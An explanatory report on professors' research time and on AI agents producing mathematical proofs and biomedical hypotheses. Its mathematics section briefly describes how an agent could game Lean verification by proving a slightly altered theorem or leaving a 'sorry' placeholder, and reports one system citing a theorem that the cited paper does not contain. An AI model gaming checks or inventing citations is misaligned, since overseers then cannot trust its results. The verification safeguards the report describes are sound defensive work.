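Professors at leading research universities thus spend less than two-fifths of their working time on research. If they spent all their administrative hours on research instead, their research time would rise by about 40%. An agent that took over half of their research work would free even more time, about nine hours a week. The survey doesn't show whether an agent could do that, because its research category covers everything from supervising students to running an analysis. The survey also leaves out the doctoral students, postdocs and staff scientists who do much of the bench work and coding, so it describes the time of people who direct research better than that of people who carry it out.

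Administrative work often increases sharply when a professor receives tenure, a permanent post. Time for research and fundraising declines over the following ten years, and Myers and colleagues calculate that extra teaching, administration and other duties account for about 80% of the decline. This suggests that some of the well-known fall in publications after tenure is due to less research time rather than a loss of ability or ambition. But their survey questioned each professor only once, so it compares different people at different career stages. Some professors may also take on committee work because they have lost interest in research.

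How productive a professor appears also depends on whether publications are counted per year or per hour of research. Myers and colleagues ranked professors both ways and found a correlation of 0.69 between the two measures. Many people with modest yearly output, especially those off the tenure track, produce a good deal in the little research time they have.

### What professors would give up for time and money

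Bertolotti and colleagues inferred each researcher's productivity from what the researcher would pay for more inputs, because there is no good unit for measuring knowledge. Suppose a professor turns each unit of an input into α units of knowledge, and each unit of knowledge is worth p to the professor in prestige, promotion or satisfaction. An extra unit of the input is then worth p × α. If p is the same for two professors and one would pay twice as much for that extra unit, that professor must expect to be twice as productive.

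The survey asked professors to consider four hypothetical five-year offers and give the lowest salary at which they would accept each one. Two offers provided extra guaranteed research funding, $250,000 in one and $1 million in the other, in return for a lower salary. The third removed all administrative duties, also for a lower salary. The fourth added 20 hours of duties a month for a higher salary.

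The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 of salary for one less hour of administration. Dividing one by the other gives a rough exchange rate between time and money:

$68 ÷ $0.10 per dollar of funding = $680 of funding per hour.

By this calculation, a typical professor would value an hour free of administration about as much as $680 in research funds. That would suggest researcher time is very scarce, but the figure is only illustrative.

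The professors did not pay anything, and people often misjudge what they would do when real money is at stake. Bertolotti and colleagues checked for careless answers by also asking what they would pay for fast internet at home. These answers correlated slightly with the answers about research inputs, a sign of some noise but not much. The variables in the model explained 82% to 96% of the variation in the answers, so the professors at least responded consistently.

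The two medians also come from separate questions, and the median professor in one need not be the median professor in the other. For example, three professors might value a dollar of funding at 5, 10 and 40 cents, and an hour at $20, $100 and $68, respectively. The medians are again 10 cents and $68, which implies that an hour is worth $680 of funding. But the professors' individual exchange rates are $400, $1,000 and $170 of funding per hour, with a median of $400.

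Professors might also spend the freed hour at home. The median salary of $140,000, spread over a 48-hour week all year, is about $56 an hour, so an offer of $68 is roughly what one would expect from people who simply want to work less. In the model, moving from light to heavy administrative duties lowers an average professor's well-being by about 20%, while a similar change in research output moves it by only a few per cent, so professors seem to dislike administration for its own sake. They would also enjoy all of the benefit of an hour's leisure, whereas much of the benefit of a dollar spent on research goes to other people. The ratio of $680 therefore probably overstates what an hour is worth to science.

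The size of the funding offers may also hide how much professors value a small amount of extra money. The median professor had only $5,000 a year in guaranteed funding, and the smaller offer was worth $50,000 a year. The first few thousand dollars might buy something the professor badly needs, and the last few thousand something much less useful. The average value can therefore be 10 cents a dollar even if the first dollar is worth far more, and whether funding is a binding constraint depends on the value of the first dollar. Two-fifths of the sample also works in the humanities and social sciences, where many projects need little equipment.

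A more direct test would compare the research of professors who were relieved of duties, by lottery or by an accident of university rules, with that of colleagues who still had those duties. It would need to record both hours and output, because if the relieved professors took more leisure and did no more research, the comparison would not show whether time limits discovery.

### Who has the resources

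The same answers led Bertolotti and colleagues to a different conclusion, that the way science distributes its resources may matter more than the total. In their model, a researcher's output is

Y = α × B^γ × R^(1−γ),

where B is the research budget, R is hours of research, α is the researcher's productivity and γ is the weight on funding. The weight is highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences. About a fifth of professors have a γ above 0.6 or below 0.2, so the balance between money and time varies a great deal from one researcher to the next.

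Productivity varies even more. Within a broad field, a professor at the 90th percentile expects to be about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio is still around 30 after adjusting for rank, type of research and other characteristics. Comparable ratios among manufacturing firms usually lie between 1.5 and 5. An hour of one researcher's time may produce as much as thirty of another's, so researcher time is hardly a single input.

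Bertolotti and colleagues then calculated how much more research would be produced if a planner divided the existing funding and duties within each field to maximize output. Total output would rise by about 160%, or 140% after allowing for differences between types of researcher. To match that gain under the present distribution, total research budgets would need to grow by about 40%, or roughly $14 billion a year across the professors whom the survey represents.

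Almost all of the gain came from reallocating funding, which alone raised output by 150%. Reallocating only the duties raised it by about 1%. The 1% and $680 figures seem at odds because they measure different things. The $680 is what professors would personally trade for an hour, while the 1% is the model's estimate of how much science would gain if one professor took over another's committee work. The model keeps the total number of duties fixed, so it does not estimate what would happen if software did the paperwork for everyone.

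Money also helps research partly by freeing researchers' time. When guaranteed funding rises for everyone in the model, professors write fewer grant applications and do about 25% more research. If they did not shift their time this way, total budgets would have to grow by 85% instead of about 40% to produce the same gain. An agent that wrote good applications might also free some of this time, at least until every competitor had one.

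Bertolotti and colleagues call their estimates plausible upper bounds. The estimates rely on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity, and if professors are overconfident, the best allocation of funds would look more unequal than it is. A real funder would also struggle to find the right people, because rank, age, gender and past publications explained very little of who had too much or too little in the model. The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution between funding and time at one, which rules out a hard ceiling from equipment by assumption.

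### Longer grants and larger grants

In another experiment in the same survey, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors to choose between grants that offered different amounts of money for different numbers of years. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer, and valued a 1% increase in the money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in the duration. This seems at first to contradict the high value that professors place on time.

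Those proportions come from a formula in which a grant's value depends on A^0.8 × D^0.2, where A is the amount and D is the duration. For a grant of $1 million over five years, a small extension is worth $50,000 per added year, a quarter of the yearly funding.

But duration here means the number of years over which a researcher can spend the money. A longer grant doesn't add hours to the week or reduce teaching. It may postpone the next application, but the same sum has to last longer. Professors can therefore badly want more time for research and still care little about when a grant ends. Larger grants can even free up time for research, where they pay part of a professor's salary in exchange for lighter duties.

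Myers and Tham also asked professors what they would do with a grant whose size and length the survey had set at random. Those offered more money were more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in a new direction. Those offered longer grants put less weight on speed and, if they had tenure, were more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as a funder realistically might, shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

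## Results in mathematics and computing that a machine can check

AI agents have suddenly added a large amount of research effort to mathematics and theoretical computer science, while other inputs have changed little. These are close to the conditions needed to test whether researcher time limits discovery. Most work in these fields needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check a finished result easily.

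### How a machine checks a result

Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write theorems and their proofs. Its kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A mathematician has to read all of a long proof in ordinary English to find out whether it holds. With Lean, an agent can submit a hundred faulty drafts without taking up anybody's time, and the error messages help it correct the next draft.

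*Eureka* (2026) describes a free proving service for researchers. Its agent proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, at an average cost of $0.17 each, including failed attempts.

An agent could pass the check by cheating, for instance by proving a slightly different theorem or by leaving a placeholder (the word "sorry" in Lean) in place of a hard step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore used a separate program called Comparator, which requires the theorem to match a trusted copy exactly, rejects unproved assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

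Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes Lean proofs, attempted 353 statements based on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. It proved or disproved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of them. One of the other three used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading is still open.

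Much of such a system's success seems to come from having a check that is easy to run. A basic loop of a model drafting and Lean checking matched all nine of AlphaProof Nexus's successes, though *Eureka* notes that the loop cost more on the hardest problems.

In computing and parts of mathematics, the answer may be an object such as an algorithm, a graph or a set of numbers. Such objects can be hard to find but easy to test, because a short program can score each candidate. Scoring can confirm that an object works, but it cannot prove that no such object exists. One collection of open problems uses this format, and its designers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

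### AlphaEvolve and the search for better programs

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, looks for such objects by changing programs and keeping the best ones. Suppose a mathematician wants a large Sidon set, which is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The mathematician first describes the problem in words and writes a simple program that outputs some valid set. The mathematician also writes an evaluator, which adds up all the pairs and returns the size of the set, or zero if two sums agree. The search then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

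1. AlphaEvolve takes some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores the output.
4. The best programs that run correctly go back into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so that the search does not settle too early on small variations of one idea. Even if only one in a thousand of the language model's changes is an improvement, the search still advances, because the system can discard the other 999 and lose only computing time.

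AlphaEvolve improves whatever its evaluator measures, so an evaluator that omits a requirement will reward useless answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used the system and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goal before it led to valid solutions. Automated search saved these experts some work but added the work of specifying exactly what they wanted.

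### Aletheia and First Proof

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel cannot read. Aletheia, a third Google DeepMind agent, writes proofs in ordinary language too. When a researcher poses a problem, a generator writes a candidate proof and a verifier checks it for errors. A reviser then tries to correct any errors before the verifier checks the proof again. Aletheia can search the web to confirm that a cited theorem exists. It returns either a proof that its verifier accepts or a message that it found no solution.

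The verifier is a language model, so its approval is much weaker evidence than the kernel's. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind ran an earlier version of Aletheia on many Erdős problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that people then graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct".

Aletheia did much better on First Proof, a challenge in which a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research in February 2026. They had not yet published the proofs, and they gave anyone about a week to try. Feng, Jung and colleagues describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) how they pasted the questions into two versions of the agent and did not intervene until it had finished. Both versions returned answers to the same six questions and none to the other four. By majority expert opinion, one version solved four and the other solved five,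 and between them they solved all six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs also appeared correct.

The score of six out of ten doesn't reflect some of the human work, because the researchers used their own expertise to choose which answer to put forward for each problem. The two versions had produced 12 answers, nine right and three wrong. On Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted the proof. None of the seven found an error, but they disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to give up rather than guess, because they consider reliability the main obstacle to wider use and expect mathematicians with little time for checking to prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

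In the second round, a formal test in May and June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. The 30 specialists they recruited to referee the answers did not know which system had written each one. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade, and Nature reported that the best single system passed six. One proof took a new route that impressed the referees. On another problem, a system cited a theorem almost identical to what it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, but that paper contained no such theorem. Referees often found that the answers explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones.

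The cheapest of the four systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost $117 for all ten problems, and the most expensive, from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799. Without a machine check, 30 referees had to meet for two days to grade the 39 answers. If all 30 worked throughout, each answer took about one and a half days of an expert's time (60 ÷ 39), which is worth far more than the roughly $12 it cost to produce an answer with ChatGPT.

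### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail who did what. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, staff set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier questions, a blowup problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.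 Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have worked 880,000 hours, about as much as 440 people work in a year. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens (the units of text a model produces) would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the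 same rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

The origin of the method is disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to produce blowups with an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster privately, extended it with extensive AI help and solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing only after word of this work had reached the company. He also says that he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

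OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI later categorically denied that Buckmaster's prompts had influenced the system. No independent process has tested either account, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

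The dispute also affects what the 88 hours can show about researcher time. If the choice of route came from people, the figure leaves out years of human work that the agents relied on. Even on OpenAI's account, the company began work because of a rumour about what other people had achieved. The rumour was wrong in its details, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a prize problem, but it helped persuade OpenAI to spend millions of dollars that week on a question open for about 90 years.

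### Algorithms, codes and physics

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. OpenAI released an AI-made refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published one too, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have lost their support.

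In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, cited the result within about a week and acknowledged AI help with some of its own proofs.

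HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), so in this case experts accepted the result quickly.

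Many questions in theoretical physics have a definite answer, but the field has no equivalent of Lean's kernel in everyday use. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Comparing an answer with a key takes little work, but someone has to produce the key, and the comparison is only as reliable as the key. A correct final answer can also come from unsound reasoning.

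### Was researcher effort the binding constraint?

In most of these cases, people added a large amount of machine effort, changed little else, and obtained results that had eluded specialists for years. This is what one would expect if a shortage of researcher effort had been limiting progress. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, so the extra effort was not held up waiting for them. For the same reason, mathematics is a poor guide to fields in which an experiment takes a month.

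Famous successes are also a biased sample. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They tried to correct for this by choosing the problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

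Each attempt cost $300, so each of the two solutions cost about $10,000 including the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, and raised the number of solved conjectures to five. By then the computing bill had passed $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed.

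Spending roughly 11 times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions. The true return was probably somewhat better, because some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again. A better model also made a large difference without extra spending. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same nominal budget as GPT-6 Astra and solved nothing. This suggests that mathematics was short of good ideas as well as working hours, which fits with how long people had already spent on some of these problems. Erdős posed one of the five in 1931, and GPT-6 Astra first disproved it in 27 hours for $405.

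The number of solutions has since risen. Epoch AI's running record of the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The record does not include how many attempts OpenAI made or what it spent, so the return on effort is unclear.

People also chose nearly all of these problems, and had often spent decades establishing that they were worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement for an intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues know of no concrete way to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. The evidence from mathematics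 supports the claim that researchers had too little time to carry out work they had already identified. It provides much less evidence about how well agents would decide what to work on.

### Proofs that nobody has yet understood

A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but other mathematicians can build on its ideas only after somebody has understood them. Erdős problem 728, for example, was the first that an AI system solved without human help or an earlier published solution. The AI wrote its proof in Lean, and a person then had to turn it into a readable paper. The resulting paper, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), says the Lean proof "may not be readily digestible". ChatGPT wrote much of the paper's text, but the human author still checked all of it by hand.

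Larger results have run into the same difficulty. Lean confirmed Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof for the forced Euler equations when the AI's English explanation was still barely readable. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks reworking the explanation, and Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. That November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The first was a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force, which already had a human-readable version as well as a Lean one.

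A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Settling the question would change little for engineers and weather forecasters, who already know from experience how far they can trust their fluid simulations. If mathematicians value a problem mainly for the methods people develop while working on it, an answer that nobody understands removes much of that value.

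One specialist would need roughly 1,100 working days, or more than four years, to read the 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October, if each took as long to read as an answer in the second First Proof round. Readers don't have to search the proofs for errors because Lean has checked them, which should save time, but understanding a proof well enough to reuse it can take longer than checking it. Bloom calls his own summaries of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions placeholders until experts can write proper papers.

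The backlog affects some results less than others. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Bloom also made progress in understanding the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The agent had built its counterexamples from a sequence of matrices. Bloom found that he could restate the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space, and he thought this was a more natural way to see why it works.

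## Biological and chemical findings tested in the laboratory

A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing whether a drug kills leukaemia cells requires growing the cells and adding the drug. Few research agents have had their findings tested in a laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* sorts 65 systems by the strongest evidence for each. Only 22 reach its "wet-lab" tier, which is defined loosely enough to include the analysis of particle-collider data. For another 39, the strongest evidence is a benchmark score. The best-known laboratory results come from Google's Co-Scientist and a system called Robin. *Nature* published both sets of results on the same day in May 2026.

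### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses, with suggested experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. A supervisor program decides which agent to run next. The work goes roughly as follows:

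1. A generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes some initial hypotheses.
2. A reflection agent reviews them. It discards obviously flawed ones quickly, then searches for earlier work on the rest and checks their assumptions one by one.
3. A ranking agent pairs similar hypotheses, simulates a debate about which is better and picks a winner.
4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.
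5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each match. In the standard formula, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 76% of the time.

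Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as it used more computing time. Later hypotheses therefore did better in debates judged by a language model, but they were not necessarily truer. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight, and Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions need larger studies.

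### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

In the first laboratory test, the researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and people then tested these on leukaemia cells. Three of the five slowed the cells' growth. The most potent was binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. A concentration of about 2 nanomolar was enough to halve growth in most of the leukaemia cell lines, while halving growth in a control line of non-leukaemia cells took a much higher concentration.

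An earlier clinical trial had tested binimetinib for this disease and found limited benefit in heavily treated patients whose cancer had mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the researchers later asked the system which patients the drug would suit, it identified frail, heavily treated ones, much like those in the earlier trial.

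The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each cell line, so a lower number means a more sensitive line.

| Cell line | Type | Concentration (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 | 18 times more sensitive |
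| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 | Control | 180 | – |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 | 4.8 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 | 9.7 times less sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap for KG-1a, which they think reflects that cell line's resemblance to stem cells. But in HL-60 and MOLM-13, KIRA6 harmed the control cells at much lower doses than the cancer cells. The result supports further work on one subtype of the disease. The team also tested seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly strengthened each other in MOLM-13 cells, but some combinations worked less well than expected in KG-1a cells.

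It is unclear whether success rates of three in five and one in three are high, because nobody tested five drugs that the oncologists had picked unaided, or five drawn at random from the same list of 2,300. Cell lines are also a lenient test. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check and say a drug that works in a dish can still fail in patients.

The liver fibrosis project did include a small comparison with a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat this scarring of the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targeting three epigenetic modifiers (proteins that change how cells read their genes) and suggested drugs to act on them. The researchers tested the drugs on organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and one of these drugs, vorinostat,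 is already approved in the US to treat a cancer. According to Google DeepMind, neither of the two drugs Peltz had chosen from his own reading and experience worked.

This result is striking, but it comes from only five drugs. If two of the five were going to work and chance alone decided who proposed each drug, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Peltz's two picks are also the choices of only one expert on one occasion.

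### A decade's work in two days

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes between bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own shell but needs a tail to inject its DNA into a cell. The team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs came to be in many bacterial species. After most of a decade they had an unpublished answer, and they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations. Its top-ranked explanation matched the team's answer that cf-PICIs take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and can therefore enter different species.

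Part of the answer was already public. In 2023, Penadés's group had reported in the title of a *Cell Host & Microbe* paper that these elements steal phage tails. The unpublished step was that tails from different phages would let the elements cross between species. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that all the pieces had been published, but separately. Co-Scientist therefore made a useful connection between known facts, a smaller achievement than rediscovering the finding from scratch.

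Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years. It might have saved the time they spent on wrong ideas, but the decade also included the experiments that showed the answer to be right, and Co-Scientist ran none. The team also already knew which of the five explanations to believe. A laboratory without that knowledge would have had to test the top suggestion, and might have started with its own favourite.

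### Robin and a drug for an eye disease

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to plan the next round. The nonprofit FutureHouse built it from three existing agents. Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidate drugs and Finch analyses data. Nature Asia lists the underlying models as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both much less capable than the models of late 2026.

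FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests the waste from light-sensing cells. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe how the system arrived at a drug:

- Robin read the literature and proposed that making these cells swallow more waste might help patients. It suggested candidate molecules, and people tested ten of them on cells.
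- Finch analysed the measurements and found that one molecule, Y-27632, increased the swallowing. This molecule blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
- Robin asked for an experiment to measure which genes the molecule affected. People ran it, and Finch found more activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
- Robin used the results of the first drug tests to propose a second set of candidates. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

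According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin chose every hypothesis and experiment, and people did all the bench work. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. The project took two and a half months, from the idea of building Robin to submitting the paper. The *Nature* version adds tests in cells from human donors and another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock and has not yet been given to people.

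The originality of the discovery is debatable. The second round of tests moved from one ROCK inhibitor to another already used in eyes, and some scientists called the idea obvious in retrospect. Robin's makers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that the discovery was not a "move 37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by a Go-playing program. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist as largely straightforward claims that a given drug will work for a given disease.

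Whether ripasudil helps patients with macular degeneration is unknown. The disease damages the back of the eye, whereas doctors have used ripasudil at the front. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases*, a review of eye scarring, notes that it is still difficult to get small-molecule drugs against scarring to the back of the eye and keep them there. An independent study, *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, found that ripasudil acts on the same type of cell in a dish. But it measured the activity of genes linked to scarring and did not test Robin's claim about cells swallowing waste.

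### OpenScientist and the scrambled data

Other agents look for discoveries in data that laboratories have already collected, which avoids the wait for new experiments. One is OpenScientist, an open-source system built on Anthropic's Claude Code. In the preprint *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tried it on four medical questions of their own. A run typically cost less than $10, and they estimate that each analysis saved weeks or months. Scripps AI Enablement puts OpenScientist in its wet-lab tier, although all four case studies used existing datasets.

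In one study, an agent read a grant proposal and carried out the planned analysis of blood tests from 325 people, to see which test best predicted Alzheimer's-related deposits in brain scans. It chose the same test as a separate human analysis. But the researchers ran it ten times while they learned how to instruct it, and found serious errors. The agent had read empty cells as zeros, so people with no brain scan counted as having healthy scans. It had also used a threshold from the literature instead of the study's own, and counted duplicate records as separate observations. People had to find these errors and correct the data and instructions, so an estimate of the time saved should subtract the hours they spent.

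OpenScientist did well when the task had a clear score. Roberts and colleagues asked it to predict survival from blood proteins in 500 people, using half to build the model and half to test it. The concordance index measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two people will die sooner, with 0.5 meaning chance. OpenScientist's model scored 0.796, against 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex. It ranked third among published models on the same data.

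The agent had more trouble with interpretation. When asked how the tangles seen in Alzheimer's disease affect the acidity of a cell's recycling compartments, it proposed that the cells make too little of certain channel proteins. An expert confirmed its measurements of gene activity, but the activity of one gene in its explanation, TMEM175, had fallen by only about 1.2%. This drop was statistically significant because the dataset contained many cells, and the agent treated it as biologically important. The cells came from only eight donors, which the agent's statistics did not properly account for.

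In the most informative test, the agent first formed four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops from milder conditions. Roberts and colleagues then gave it a second dataset of 162 samples and, as a control, a copy in which they had randomly reassigned the disease stages so that there were no real differences between them to find. In the real data, the agent found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages and support for three of its hypotheses. In the scrambled copy, it found 582 differences and described the signal as weak.

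That is a large gap, but 582 is still a lot of differences to find between meaningless groups. The agent blamed data processing and did not recognize that the labels were wrong. It also rejected its remaining hypothesis, about which stage brings the biggest change, in both datasets. Roberts and colleagues count this agreement as a replication, but it cannot be one because the scrambled labels carry no information about stages. They concede in their discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support after scrambling, although they report in their results that all three supported hypotheses failed. When an agent finds patterns in noise, the people checking its findings have more work.

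### Kosmos and its accuracy

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, is built for much longer investigations. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, which analyse data or search the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final report links to the code or paper behind it.

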